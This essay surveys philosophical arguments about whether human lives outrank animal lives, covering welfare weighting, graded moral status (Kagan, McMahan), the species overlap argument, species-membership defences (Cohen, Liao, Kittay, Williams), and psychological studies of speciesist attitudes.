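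Many people would give a hospital's only dose of a drug to a woman of 30 rather than a woman of 90, because the younger woman has more to gain. But hardly anyone thinks murdering the older woman is a lesser crime. In his 1992 paper, McMahan assumed that, other things being equal, killing is more wrong the worse the death is for the victim. If nothing else made a difference, the older woman's murder would be only a twenty-fifth as wrong as the younger woman's. A defender of ranking by contents therefore needs a reason, separate from the comparison of contents, why killing either woman is equally wrong. That reason could be a right not to be killed that does not depend on how much life is left. The defender must then say whether the man with dementia has that right and why the dog does not.

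Adding up welfare creates the opposite difficulty. If the woman's death counts for 400 and a dog's for 4, then 101 dogs outweigh her. With the stronger ties, 26 dogs do. Small gains add up in the same way. If a year out of a cage is worth 0.083 of a healthy human year, a campaign that frees 1,000 hens for one year does as much good as giving someone 83 more years of healthy life. On Grilo's lower figure for chickens, the same campaign is still worth about seven years.

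Some supporters accept these results and conclude that people have badly neglected animals. They can fairly say that intuitions about large numbers are unreliable, and that most people have never thought seriously about what a thousand caged hens go through. But anyone who believes that one person should come before any number of dogs cannot base that belief on sums of welfare. One way to avoid these results is to apply Mill's test, under which no amount of a lower pleasure can outweigh a higher one. But then no amount of relief for hens could justify taking a good novel away from one reader. The other way is to let *w* differ, so that a unit of welfare counts for more in a human than in a hen.

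## Ranking lives by grades of moral status

Someone who lets *w* differ can accept every estimate of what a hen feels and still give people priority. In this second defence of human priority, a higher moral status brings a greater weight, stronger rights, or both. The Yale philosopher Shelly Kagan uses "unitarianism" for the rival view that people and animals share a single moral status. Singer, who holds that "pain is pain", is a unitarian.

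The philosopher Dick Timmer distinguishes two ways moral status can vary. Beings can differ in how strong the reasons are to protect their interests, and in how many of their interests and rights count at all. For example, a dog's pain might count half as much as a child's, or it might count in full while the dog lacks the child's right not to be killed for someone else's benefit.

### One line between persons and animals

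Immanuel Kant drew a single line. He held that nobody may treat a rational agent merely as a means to something else, and he thought animals were not rational agents because instinct settles what they do. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick considered a view that is kinder to animals, under the slogan "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On that view a farmer may kill one cow to save two others, but a surgeon may not kill one patient to save two others. Nozick doubted that utilitarianism was the whole truth even about animals. He tied people's special protection to rationality, free will, moral agency and the ability to guide one's life by an overall plan, according to Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*

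Jeff McMahan calls his version of the line the "threshold of respect", which a being crosses once it has some minimum of self-awareness and rationality. In *Challenges to Human Equality* (2008), McMahan explains that below the threshold, the wrongness of killing depends on the strength of the victim's interest in continuing to live. Above it, killing is wrong because it fails to respect the victim's worth, which is the same for everyone. This gives a reason, which ranking by contents did not, why murdering the woman of 90 is as wrong as murdering the woman of 30, although the older woman loses far less. It also explains why nobody may kill either woman to save any number of dogs.

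McMahan (2021), in *Suffering and Moral Status*, supports the idea of a higher moral status with a transplant case. A 20-year-old will die unless she gets a new organ within twelve hours. Surgeons could get one by killing a young pig with ten years to live, or by secretly killing a man who has a few days left, no family and no unfinished projects, and who has refused to die for her. The pig would lose more good life than the man, and the man's organ is slightly more likely to work. McMahan still thinks the surgeons should kill the pig.

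Most people would surely agree. A unitarian might say that the man's refusal makes the difference. But the pig hasn't consented either, so it seems that anyone who gives them both the same rights must forbid both killings or allow both. To avoid this, the unitarian can say that a person's considered refusal has a moral importance that nothing in a pig's mind could have, but that comes close to granting persons a higher status.

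A sharp line fits badly with capacities that grow in small steps. A child becomes self-aware gradually, so there is no week in which it first becomes wrong to sacrifice her for the greater good. If the line is low enough to include toddlers, it probably includes chimpanzees too. McMahan therefore sketched an account with two lines. A being between them has some protection, which gets stronger as its capacities develop. In an example with invented numbers, someone might have to save three lives to justify killing a being just above the lower line, and 1,000 to justify killing one just below the upper line.

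On this account, children gradually become the equals of adults, as they do in other respects. But McMahan leaves open whether anyone may sacrifice a person barely above the upper line to save a million beings barely below it. If not, a tiny difference in capacity still matters enormously. If so, the upper line does not give everyone above it the same protection.

### Kagan's hierarchy

Kagan's *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019) defends a hierarchy with more levels. His overview of the book, *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, starts from two ideas. The first is that some beings have the features that underlie moral standing to a greater degree than others, or in more sophisticated forms. The second is that beings with more of those features should count for more, unless something special prevents it.

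Status is then the multiplier *w*. Set a person's status at 1 and a hen's, for illustration, at 0.2. If an injury would take ten units of welfare from either of them, the hen's loss counts as 2 and the person's as 10. Someone who could prevent only one of the injuries should help the person. But the same injury to six hens would count as 12, so someone choosing between six hens and one person should help the hens.

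A lower multiplier therefore raises the number of animals needed to outweigh a person, but enough animals still would. On the invented scale used earlier, the woman's death counted for 400 and a dog's for 4, so it took more than 100 dogs to outweigh her. If a dog's status is 0.2, it takes more than 500. Anyone who thinks that no number of dogs would be enough has to appeal to rights as well as weights. Kagan thinks animals may have rights too, though weaker than people's.

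Kagan worries that readers will take his view as a defence of how people treat animals now, which he calls "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions". The arithmetic supports him, because treating hens better still does a lot of good when they have a lower moral status. Keeping 1,000 hens out of cages for a year was equivalent to about 83 years of healthy human life when a hen's welfare had full weight, and it is still equivalent to nearly 17 at a status of 0.2.

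McMahan prefers to give the lowest beings a multiplier of 1 and persons a higher one, so that no being's suffering is discounted. He imagines a mind that feels pleasure and pain but has no memories, desires or hopes. If its suffering is −100, a person's is −90, and the person's multiplier is 2, the person's suffering counts as −180 and takes priority. A scale that sets persons at 1 and lower beings at fractions can give the same ratios, since 0.2 to 1 is the same ratio as 1 to 5.

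McMahan's intuitions are less settled when the victim is an ordinary animal. He recalls having kidney stones, with pain so extreme that he couldn't think, and supposes that a dog could feel almost exactly the same. If a stranger could help only one of them and tossed a coin to choose, McMahan doubts that he could complain in good faith that his higher status should have decided it. Yet he finds it hard to see why status should affect how wrong it is to kill a being but not how wrong it is to hurt it. He is inclined to conclude that an animal's suffering matters less than a person's equal suffering, though not much less.

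### Whether hierarchy discounts animals twice

In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher Nicolas Delon argues that Kagan's hierarchy double counts. An animal's simpler mind may already reduce the welfare it can gain or lose, and the multiplier then discounts that welfare again. For example, if a chicken's welfare range is 0.332 of a human's and its status is 0.2, the worst pain it can feel counts for about a fifteenth of the worst human pain, instead of the third that its range alone would imply.

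In reply, Kagan first denies that the size of a harm alone determines how much it matters. McMahan reports that Kagan points to desert and fair distribution, either of which can make equal amounts of suffering matter unequally. If so, one trait can properly count twice, by affecting both the size of a harm or benefit and how much it matters. For example, a gift of $100 usually does more for a poor woman than for a rich one, and many people also think that benefits matter more when they go to someone who is badly off.

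This makes double counting permissible in principle, but it doesn't establish that mental capacity should count twice. The obvious reason to favour the poor woman is that she has less. The philosopher David DeGrazia asks how someone's intelligence could be relevant to how much a given amount of pain matters, and Kagan assumes an answer in his second thought without giving one. A unitarian can reverse the presumption and hold that equal pains count equally unless someone gives a reason why they shouldn't.

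Kagan's better argument concerns the consequences of unitarianism, the view that animals have the same moral status as people. Suppose we combine it with the principle that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off. A mouse has much less welfare in its life than almost any human, so we would have to help mice before poor people when the benefits were equal. Arneson also finds it implausible to apply this principle to comparisons between persons and other animals. Giving mice a lower status would avoid the result, but so would dropping the principle and adding up welfare without regard to who is worse off, as Singer does.

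### The species overlap argument

Kant, Nozick, McMahan and Kagan all connect higher status with capacities such as reason and self-awareness, and humans differ greatly in these. The species overlap argument, which philosophers also call the argument from marginal cases, uses this fact against them:

1. If a capacity is what gives beings a higher moral status, then beings with that capacity have the status and beings without it do not, whatever their species.
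2. If no animal has a capacity, some humans lack it too.
3. If every human has a capacity, some animals have it too.
4. So no capacity gives a higher status to all humans and to no animals.

Jeremy Bentham had noticed the overlap by the early nineteenth century, observing in a passage Arneson quotes that a grown horse or dog is far more rational than a month-old baby. McMahan distinguishes humans who have lost the relevant capacities, such as people with severe dementia, from those who have yet to gain them, such as babies. Others are born with cognitive disabilities so severe that they will never have these capacities.

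On the two-level view, a man with a disability of that kind falls below the line, so others may sacrifice him for the greater good whenever they may sacrifice a pig with a similar mind. The graded view avoids a sudden drop in status at the line, but it still gives the man the same status as the pig and applies the same multiplier to their pain.

The first premise requires only consistency, so people can satisfy it by raising the moral status of animals instead of lowering that of humans. The American philosopher James Rachels used it to raise animals, arguing that it is a mistake to treat a baby with Tay-Sachs disease, which destroys the brain and kills in early childhood, with more respect than an intelligent and sensitive chimpanzee. In "Our Fellow Creatures" (2005), McMahan remarks that almost everyone disagrees with this implication.

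### Accepting the implication

Kagan accepts, with some reluctance, that humans who fall far short of being persons have a lower moral status. McMahan's account, which draws two lines between levels of status, puts many of them at the intermediate level with some of the higher animals. On a strict version of such a ranking, a nurse with one dose of morphine should give it to a patient who can reason rather than to a disabled patient who cannot and is in slightly worse pain, which most people would think cruel.

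Kagan softens the conclusion by appealing to "practical realism", the idea that moral rules should suit people's limited knowledge and motivation. People are bad at telling which humans fall just short of being persons, and they may be unable to bring themselves to treat disabled humans like animals. The best rules might therefore give every human full status except in the most extreme and unmistakable cases.

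This would protect many people, but for the wrong reason. The disabled patient's status would depend on the nurse's uncertainty and compassion. If doctors invented a reliable test of personhood, or if people grew more callous, the rules might change even though nothing about him had changed.

### Appealing to potential

Protecting babies is easier to justify, because they will normally become persons. This explains well why nobody may injure a baby, since a person will later live with the injury. McMahan argues that it explains much less about why nobody may kill one. If someone kills a baby painlessly, no later person exists to suffer from it, and it is unclear why a nature the baby does not yet have should govern how others treat the baby now.

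Potential also fails to cover people born with the most severe disabilities, unless they have it in some hidden sense. The philosopher Rahul Kumar has suggested that all humans share a nature directed towards rational self-government, even if something stops it from developing. McMahan tests this against the ways a brain can fail to develop. Some people may have normal genes for brain growth that are blocked. In others the genes may be defective or missing, so nothing in the person was ever directed towards rationality. If potential were the basis of status, two people with the same disability could differ in status because their genes differed.

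If someone with missing genes still has potential because a treatment might one day supply them, as a defender could say, then so does a kitten, because a treatment might supply them to it too. The philosopher Michael Tooley imagined injecting a kitten with a chemical that would cause its brain to develop until it was rational. McMahan agrees with him that there would be no more reason to spare the kitten just after the injection than just before it. If they are right, potential confers little status even on beings that plainly have it, including babies.

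### Appealing to what a being could have been

Kagan replies that a being's status can depend on what it could have been. In a lecture described on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, he argued that most people are not speciesists, because nobody thinks Superman matters less for belonging to another species. He called them "personists", who give persons a higher status whatever their species. He then extended this to "modal personism", which also gives a higher status to modal persons, beings that are not persons and cannot become persons but could have been. A man whose brain failed to develop normally could have been a person if his early life had gone differently, whereas a pig could not. On this view, the man ranks above a pig with the same mental capacities.

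Even if this works, he still ranks below persons, and Kagan claims only that it softens the implication. DeGrazia (2016) doubts that it works at all. In a passage from *Modal Personhood and Moral Status* quoted by the bioethics news site BioEdge, he writes that people may reasonably regret that an accident kept someone from becoming a person, but that this is not clearly a reason to give that individual a higher status. A woman who lost an election by ten votes could have been mayor, and her supporters may regret that she isn't, but she has no authority to sign the city's contracts.

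In *On 'Modal Personism'*, McMahan objects to how Kagan defines modal persons. A healthy newborn is not a modal person by Kagan's definition, because it can still become a person. A baby born without most of its brain is a modal person if it could have developed normally. It is hard to believe that the second baby has the higher status. Kagan could widen the category to include beings that may yet become persons. But a late foetus is closer to being a person than a severely disabled adult is, so it might rank above the adult. And if gene therapy could slowly turn a dog into a person, dogs might qualify too.

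McMahan also objects on grounds of personal identity. He believes that each of us is essentially a conscious mind, so a body that never had the capacity for consciousness could not have been any of us. He thinks that in most cases of severe disability, the physical basis for becoming a person is gone before consciousness begins, so few of the people Kagan wants to protect could have been persons. This objection depends on a theory of identity that McMahan admits is controversial. The case of the two babies is a more damaging objection and does not depend on that theory.

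In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Singer says Kagan has misread his argument against speciesism, and he also rejects Kagan's alternative, modal personism. He replies that philosophers in the natural law tradition have long defended a similar view, and that others have long criticised it. That tradition holds that every human has a rational nature, even those who can never use it. This history doesn't show that modal personism is wrong, but its defenders need to answer the old objections. A defender who wants every human to have full status may do better to appeal to species membership itself instead of capacities.

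### Equality among persons

Even if every human could reason better than any animal, some humans would still reason better than others. *Escaping Species Hierarchy*, a 2025 book review on the IACL-AIDC Blog, describes an Enlightenment debate that centered on such differences. The naturalist Jean-Claude Delamétherie saw a continuum between humans and animals, and then among humans too. His opponent Jean-Baptiste Salaville defended human equality and almost completely disregarded the interests of animals.

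Sebo (2019), in a review of Kagan's book, notes that if moral status comes in degrees, some humans could have higher status than others. If one woman's capacities give her a status of 1.02 and another's give her 0.98, ten units of welfare count as 10.2 for the first and 9.8 for the second. Kagan thinks the differences among ordinary adults are small enough to ignore in practice. But even a very small difference can break a tie. If both women needed the last bed in intensive care and would benefit equally, the hospital would have a reason to give it to the one with greater capacities.

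The American philosopher John Rawls offered a solution in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) by basing equality on what he called a "range property". Points inside a circle lie at different distances from its centre, but all are equally inside it. Similarly, people differ in their capacity to form a conception of the good and in their sense of justice, but everyone who has both to some minimum degree is equally a moral person, with the same basic rights.

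Arneson agrees that Rawls has picked out relevant capacities, but doubts that Rawls gives any good reason why having more of them should make no difference above a minimum level. He compares such theories to a morality on which being taller is better, but everyone over six feet is a first-class citizen. If height is what matters, it is hard to see why someone of seven feet should not outrank someone of six feet one. Rawls also never specifies that minimum. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* argues more generally that a theory has to justify both the property that confers status and how much of it a being needs.

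Defenders of equal moral status could look for a capacity that people either have or lack, with nothing in between. Kantians might suggest the power to set oneself a goal. Arneson imagines a creature that sets only three goals in its life, one each decade, and each is to have lunch. Hardly anyone would call it a person for having that power. Personhood seems to depend on setting sensible goals and responding well to complicated reasons, which people do better or worse. Kantians could instead propose the capacity to try to do what is right, but Arneson expects people to differ in that as well.

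Christiano (2014) describes two options for someone who accepts that people differ in rational capacity. The first allows some differences in status but keeps people equal in another respect. The second treats differences above a threshold like differences in natural talent, which call for redistribution but do not affect status. The second option is more attractive because it would give a man who reasons poorly a claim to extra help, whereas a multiplier would discount his interests. But it still relies on a threshold, so it needs an answer to Arneson's question.

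Kagan again answers with practical realism. People could not reliably sort beings into dozens of levels, so he expects the best rules to have about half a dozen. For illustration, he suggests one level for persons, one for animals such as apes and dolphins, one for dogs and pigs, one for rabbits and cows, one for fish and most birds, and one for insects. People would usually go by species, because nobody can examine every animal, but they would make exceptions for clear cases, such as a golden retriever that wrote poetry. With so few levels, ordinary adults would very likely all share the same one.

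This gives everyone equal status in practice, but only as a useful simplification. If a cheap and accurate test of rationality became available, the best rules might have more levels and place ordinary adults on different ones. Arneson considers a similar proposal and doubts that it captures what people believe. He is sure that many people are more intelligent than he is, but he regards his right to live as he chooses as equal to anyone else's. That equality doesn't seem to depend on anyone being unable to tell who is more intelligent.

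Singer does not base equality on a shared capacity. In a passage that Bonnie Steinbock quotes in *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality* (1978), he writes that equality is "a prescription of how we should treat humans" and does not describe any actual equality among them. His reason for the prescription is the principle of equal consideration, which faces less difficulty over where to draw the line between beings that count morally and those that don't. Sentience may come in degrees too, but a being that can barely feel has little at stake, so it matters little which side of the line it falls on.

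Arneson came to think that utilitarianism has a real, though not decisive, advantage, because utilitarians do not have to explain why unequal people have equal status. But utilitarianism also gives humans no higher status than other animals. He points out that if a rat's toothache is slightly worse than a child's and only one of them can have relief, utilitarianism favours relieving the rat.

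## Ranking lives by membership of the human species

Species membership has an advantage over reason or self-awareness as a basis for human priority, because every human belongs to the human species and no other animal does. Anyone who relies on it avoids the species overlap argument and does not have to rank some humans above others. But it is hard to explain why a being's species should matter morally.

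Being human might matter in itself, so that any rational being should respect it, or it might matter only to other humans, as a daughter matters especially to her parents. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, shows the difference by imagining Martians who understand morality. If being human matters in itself, the Martians must treat a severely disabled man better than a pig with a similar mind. Otherwise, they need only respect his family's attachment to him, much as they should respect people's attachment to their pets.

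### Cohen's appeal to kinds

Carl Cohen (1986), in *The Case for the Use of Animals in Biomedical Research*, defends animal experiments with a theory of rights. He defines a right as a claim that one party can make against another, so rights exist only among beings that can make and answer moral claims. He argues that wolves and monkeys, unlike humans, cannot judge that they ought to act against their own interest, so a scientist who kills a laboratory animal violates no right. Cohen accepts that people still have obligations to animals. He says, for example, that he owes his dog exercise and visits to the vet, though she has no right to them.

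Newborns and people with severe brain damage cannot make moral claims either. Cohen replies that "the issue is one of kind", so each person does not have to pass a test of moral capacity. He argues that humans are the kind of being that can give or refuse consent, and that disabled humans belong to that kind. He adds that disabled humans retain something that animals never had. But people born with the most severe disabilities never had the capacity for moral judgement, so it is unclear what they have retained apart from membership of the species.

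McMahan objects that a trait does not become part of an individual's nature just because most of her species has it. He imagines that all humans are born sinful and deserve hell, except for one woman, whom God has made without sin. If individuals deserve whatever suits their kind, she deserves hell too. Most people would expect a just God to judge her by what she herself is like. Cohen's reasoning seems much less attractive when it lowers someone's status than when it raises it.

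In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), McMahan makes a similar point by imagining a "superchimp", a chimpanzee who receives a genetic treatment as a newborn and grows up with a mind like a ten-year-old child's. Chimpanzees are not a kind that can make moral claims, so a strict reading of Cohen's theory would let a laboratory infect the superchimp with hepatitis while he begged the staff to stop. Cohen could avoid this by allowing a being to have rights either through its own capacities or through its kind. That would protect both the superchimp and the disabled man, but it would not explain why belonging to a kind should be enough when the being lacks the capacities.

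If most chimpanzees received the treatment, the ability to reason might become normal for their kind, and an untreated chimpanzee might then gain rights without having changed at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, defenders answer that a species norm doesn't depend on what most members can do, so reason would still be the norm for humans even if most of them lost it. Defenders then need some other way to establish what the norm is.

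Lee (2017), in *Having a Rational Nature as the Basis for Being a Subject*, defends the natural law view that each individual human has a rational nature. This view avoids deriving an individual's status from the rest of the species, but it must answer McMahan's objection to Kumar about people with missing genes.

### Liao's genetic basis for moral agency

In *The Basis of Human Moral Status*, the philosopher S. Matthew Liao (2010) proposes that a being has rights if it has the "genetic basis for moral agency", meaning the genes that normally produce the ability to act on moral reasons. These genes must be active and working together, but they need not produce that ability. In some genetic disorders, for example, amino acids build up and poison a child's brain. An early change of diet often allows normal development, which suggests to Liao that the genes for moral agency were present all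 along.

He does not mention species in his account. Animals with the right genes would have rights, and so would a machine with something that worked similarly.

In *Moral Status, Speciesism, and Liao's Genetic Account*, Grau (2010) imagines a girl called Betsy with a genetic disorder that will prevent her from ever being a moral agent. Doctors tell her parents that her genes for moral agency are intact. Months later, they say that they mixed up the test results and that Betsy lacks one of those genes. On Liao's account, her parents can no longer be sure that she has rights, although she is the same child. Liao could answer that having the genes is only one way to qualify. But he would then need another criterion that covers Betsy, and if it also covered all other humans, the genetic one would be unnecessary.

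The account also seems to give rights to things that few people would protect. Liao accepts that a cabbage might have rights if scientists inserted the genes and they became properly integrated. Grau supposes that such a cabbage is damaged so that it can never feel or think. Liao holds that a rescuer should save a human before a turtle because only the human has rights, so it seems the rescuer should also save the damaged cabbage before the turtle. The same would be true of a lawnmower with the right hardware and software, even if it were damaged and could never feel anything. Liao could reply that a cabbage that feels nothing has no interests for its rights to protect. But that reply would also exclude a baby born without most of its brain, whom his account probably covers.

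Grau suspects that people value these genes only for what they normally produce. If so, it is hard to see why the genes should give rights to someone in whom they will never produce it. Liao (2012), in *The Genetic Account of Moral Status*, rejects this objection and the others. But he needs to show that the genes are valuable in themselves. The possibility of a machine equivalent makes that harder, because it suggests that what matters is the genes' function.

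### Kittay and shared human life

The American philosopher Eva Feder Kittay has a daughter, Sesha, with severe cognitive disabilities. *At the Margins of Moral Personhood* (Kittay, 2005) argues that moral personhood depends partly on relationships, not only on what an individual can do. Kittay often says that each of us is "some mother's child". A mother cannot care properly for a disabled daughter if everyone else treats the girl as though she didn't matter, so respecting the mother's work requires respecting her child.

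If this respect depended on a current relationship, a disabled orphan would have a weaker claim to it than a disabled child with devoted parents. Kittay's phrase covers the orphan, who was once somebody's child too. But a piglet also has a mother, so Kittay has to explain what is special about human relationships. In a manuscript that McMahan quotes, she writes that humans share a form of life, with its own activities, hopes, fears and ways of knowing one another.

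McMahan replies that the people she most wants to protect may share this life the least. He describes two dogs, Lupa and Remus, whom the philosopher George Pitcher and his partner loved as surrogate children. The dogs returned their affection and knew all of Pitcher's friends. Some severely disabled humans and some psychopaths cannot take part in other people's lives to that extent. If the strength of a claim depends on how fully someone shares this life, Lupa might have a stronger claim than some humans. A remote tribe whose language and customs are strange to us would also have a weaker claim than our neighbours.

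The philosopher Stephen Mulhall, who takes a view like Kittay's, answers that disabled people miss out on our common life through a misfortune that could have happened to any of us, whereas a dog has suffered no misfortune by being a dog. McMahan objects that these people still miss out, so sharing a life can't be what gives them their status. Mulhall can reply that their status never depended on sharing a life, and that seeing someone as a fellow human already includes seeing that he has a claim on us. This reply fits how most people respond to a disabled child, but it restates the conviction that McMahan wants justified.

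Kittay also doubts that anyone can be certain that a human has only an animal's mental capacities. McMahan thinks such people very probably exist, because brains develop gradually and can stop at any stage. Even if he is right, it may be impossible to tell who they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that the longer families and professionals spend with people who at first seemed unresponsive, the more wishes and moods they find in them. Talking to someone as though she understands can also help her to develop. This is a good practical reason to presume that every human has full status, though it is weaker for those who cannot respond at all.

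Kittay returned to the subject in her address as outgoing president of the American Philosophical Association's Eastern Division. She asked why all humans should have moral status regardless of their individual traits, according to the Blog of the APA's *Eastern APA 2017* (2017). *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive Disability Ethics and Policies* concludes that her dispute with McMahan rests on deep convictions about who belongs among moral equals, and that neither side can prove the other wrong.

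### Williams and the universe's approval

In "The Human Prejudice", a 2002 lecture published in 2006, the British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that everyone's reasons run out at some point, including those of people who object to favouring humans. He rejected older religious pictures of the world that gave humans a special place, and held that the universe has no point of view from which anything is important or unimportant. People who favour humans therefore don't have to claim that humans matter more absolutely. They can say instead that "human beings matter more to us" (Williams, quoted in Grau 2016, *A Sensible Speciesism?*). For Williams, the fact that a human is trapped in a burning building is by itself a reason to send help.

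Williams questions his critics' preferences. Someone who ranks lives by rationality or self-awareness has to say why those traits count. If they count because people value them, the same reason applies to being human, which people also value. If the world is simply better for containing them, the critic has brought back the idea of a universe that cares which traits flourish. A University of Oregon page on *The Human Prejudice* gives Williams's own summary of the charge, that the critics are the ones projecting human attitudes onto the universe.

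But Williams's critics don't need a cosmic standard of importance either. The university course notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* point out that people who judge humans and animals to be equally important also do so from a human point of view. They can start from the view that suffering is bad wherever it occurs. Grau accepts that Williams has no real argument against someone who values sentience but not humanity as such. Williams's argument therefore lets humans defend their preference, but doesn't show that everyone has to share it.

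Williams also attacked the ideal of impartial concern. Some philosophers test moral judgements by imagining an observer who takes on everyone's suffering equally. Williams thought the observer would find this an unendurable nightmare and want to annihilate the planet. In a 2009 reply, Peter Singer objected that the observer would also feel everyone's happiness, so only an extreme pessimist would expect that result. Grau defends Williams by arguing that no sane being could bear so much pain, whatever pleasures came with it. That may be true, but impartiality doesn't require anyone to feel all the pain in the world, just as a hospital manager can share out beds fairly without feeling what every patient feels.

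### The comparison with racism

Racists also favour people because they are "one of us", so anyone who defends loyalty to the species has to explain how it differs from racism. Cohen, who declares "I am a speciesist", calls the comparison insidious. He says that no morally relevant difference separates the races, whereas humans differ enormously from rats because humans can reflect morally and govern themselves. This answers the charge for most adults, but by appealing to their capacities rather than their species. For humans who lack those capacities, Cohen has only his argument about kinds.

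He also claims that if a rodent's pain counted equally with a human's, either rodents would have every human right or humans would have none. This does not follow, because an animal's pain can count in full even if the animal lacks a person's rights.

Williams answers without appealing to capacities. He observes that racists and sexists often discriminate without stating a reason. When they do give reasons, they usually claim that the other group is less intelligent or less moral, and these claims turn out to be rationalisations. People who favour humans do so openly and seldom feel they need a further reason. The Daily Princetonian's *Finding humanity in movie aliens* (2002) reports another answer from the lecture, that oppressed human groups eventually speak up for themselves but animals never will, so the only question is how humans should treat them.

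The bioethicist Julian Savulescu replied that a racist could stop making excuses and say that race simply matters to him. Grau thinks this misses the point, because Williams was describing how the attitudes usually work, and admitted that the difference did not prove that favouring humans was free of prejudice. If so, the difference does little to answer the charge of prejudice. A racist who admits that he simply favours his own race is more honest than one who lies about intelligence, but his treatment of other people is no more acceptable. And if being unable to protest weakened a claim to equal treatment, babies would have a weaker claim than adults.

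McMahan thinks that species membership, like race, is purely biological. It involves neither the close relationships of family nor the shared values of culture. Grau objects that the ordinary idea of a human being is much older than genetics and doesn't depend on it. Savulescu had imagined a discovery that half the population is made of silicon instead of carbon. He expected most people would hardly mind, and inferred that species doesn't matter to them. Grau replies that people would still regard their silicon neighbours as human, so the case shows only that the biologist's definition doesn't matter to them. Grau's account makes loyalty to humans less like racism, but it also makes "human" harder to distinguish from "person", since the silicon neighbours seem to qualify by living as humans do.

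### Whose side are we on?

Williams compares loyalty to the species with loyalty to a culture, and tests it with stories about aliens. In one, the aliens are benevolent, reasonable, and much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they plan to manage humanity for the best, painlessly removing its prejudices and some of its cultural peculiarities. In a harsher version, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until humans are gone. Williams thinks "Which side are you on?" is then the only question left to ask.

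*Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), published on Speaking of Research, a website that defends animal experiments, asks the same question about malevolent aliens who attack the planet. This makes the question too easy, because anyone may resist an unjust attack. Williams's aliens pose a harder question because they might be right. He suspected that people who reject loyalty to the species would have to side with them. If such people hesitated, they could not rule out that their hesitation was what they would call a self-serving prejudice.

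Williams sided with humans. He thought people already understand what it means to defend a way of life against outsiders who want to absorb it, even if the outsiders mean well. He acknowledged that lies and violence often accompany such loyalties, but saw nothing to loathe in humans' sense of themselves as a species.

Singer accepted the challenge, though he found it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would ever see no alternative to removing humanity. If removing humanity were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thought people should reject their "tribal instincts" and take the side that does what is right. Savulescu suggested that self-interest might justify resistance even if morality did not. Grau objects that Williams had asked for a moral justification.

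Someone who rejects loyalty to the species can still argue that beings who can run their own lives have a right to do so, and that humans may therefore refuse to be managed by others, however well. The same right would let a quarrelsome alien species refuse management by well-meaning humans. Most people would surely agree that the aliens could refuse, and loyalty to humans cannot explain why. Singer cannot use this argument, because as a utilitarian he gives the right no weight apart from its effects on welfare. Williams's stories are therefore a much greater problem for utilitarians than for people who believe that all persons have rights.

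His question also presupposes that species determines the sides. White Southerners who supported the American civil rights movement faced much the same question from their neighbours, and "the side that does what is right" was a good answer.

### Helping one's own and harming outsiders

Even a legitimate loyalty only permits people to help their own first, not to harm outsiders. A father may pay for his daughter's operation before a stranger's, but he may not take a kidney from the stranger's child to save his daughter. If loyalty to the species works like loyalty to family, a firefighter may rescue a child before a dog, and a government may fund hospitals before animal shelters. That loyalty would not justify killing animals for food or infecting a monkey to test a vaccine, because these practices harm outsiders.

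A defender of animal research could answer that the rule against harming strangers protects only beings with rights. That may be true, but then the animals' lack of rights justifies the experiment, and loyalty adds nothing. Cohen argues this way, first denying that animals have rights and then claiming that researchers should use more animals, not fewer, to spare human volunteers from risk. Anyone who rejects his account of rights cannot reach the same conclusion from loyalty alone.

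Loyalty also changes the meaning of *w*, the weight of a unit of welfare. In a hierarchy of moral status, *w* depends on who gains or loses, but under partiality it also depends on who is choosing. Suppose that loyalty allows a human rescuer to multiply human losses by five. On the invented scale used earlier, a woman's death then counts for 2,000 and a dog's for 4, so more than 500 dogs would be needed to outweigh her. A Martian rescuer would have no reason to multiply by five, so 101 dogs would be enough. Partiality can therefore justify humans in putting one another first, but it cannot show that a human life is worth more than a dog's.

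McMahan doubts that loyalty to the species does good overall. He argues that it may encourage people to care for severely disabled humans, but it also encourages them to treat animals as mere means, and far more animals suffer from this than disabled humans benefit. His comparison is fair for species loyalty as people practise it now, but a loyalty that only allowed people to help other humans first would do much less harm. The philosophers who defend species loyalty seem to want something closer to this milder form. Williams wrote that extending sympathy to other animals is itself a human disposition, and Grau finds the arguments against factory farming "utterly convincing".

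### What people do when they have to choose

Both sides make claims about what people value. Savulescu points out that doctors withdraw feeding tubes from patients with severe brain damage, and infers that people care about the traits of persons, not about being human. Grau replies with the philosopher Cora Diamond's example that people do not eat their dead. The philosopher Sophie-Grace Chappell argues in *On the very idea of criteria for personhood* that people see a creature as a person before they apply any test, and that they usually see human animals this way.

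Experiments mostly support Williams's description. In "Humans First" (2022), Lucius Caviola and colleagues report six studies with 2,217 participants. Most participants gave priority to humans even when the animals were described as having equal or more advanced mental capacities. This counts against Kagan's claim that most people are personists, not speciesists. Capacities did make some difference, but participants thought they mattered more for animals than for humans. Many participants also judged that every creature should put its own species first, while some thought that humans simply have more value. The evidence is weaker if participants could not imagine an animal with a mind as advanced as a human's, or if they were thinking of the human's family.

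Caviola, Jim Everett and Nadira Faber had already developed a scale of speciesist attitudes in "The Moral Standing of Animals" (2019). They ran five studies with students and online samples of the general public. People's scores stayed fairly stable over four weeks and helped predict their food choices and their willingness to give to animal charities. Participants' beliefs about each species' intelligence and sentience did not fully explain why they valued some species less than others. People with higher scores also tended to express more racism, sexism and homophobia.

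That correlation suggests similar psychological habits support these attitudes, which is some evidence against the sharp difference Williams saw between them. But it doesn't show that favouring humans is as unjustified as racism. People who like hierarchies may accept both good and bad ones, and many people who favour humans are not racists.

Children seem to favour humans less than adults do. In "Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do" (2021), Matti Wilks and colleagues gave rescue dilemmas to 622 participants, who were either adults or children aged five to nine. Many children valued a dog's life as much as a human's, and they often chose to save several dogs over one person. They valued pigs less, but most would save ten pigs rather than one human. Almost all the adults would save one human rather than 100 dogs or pigs.

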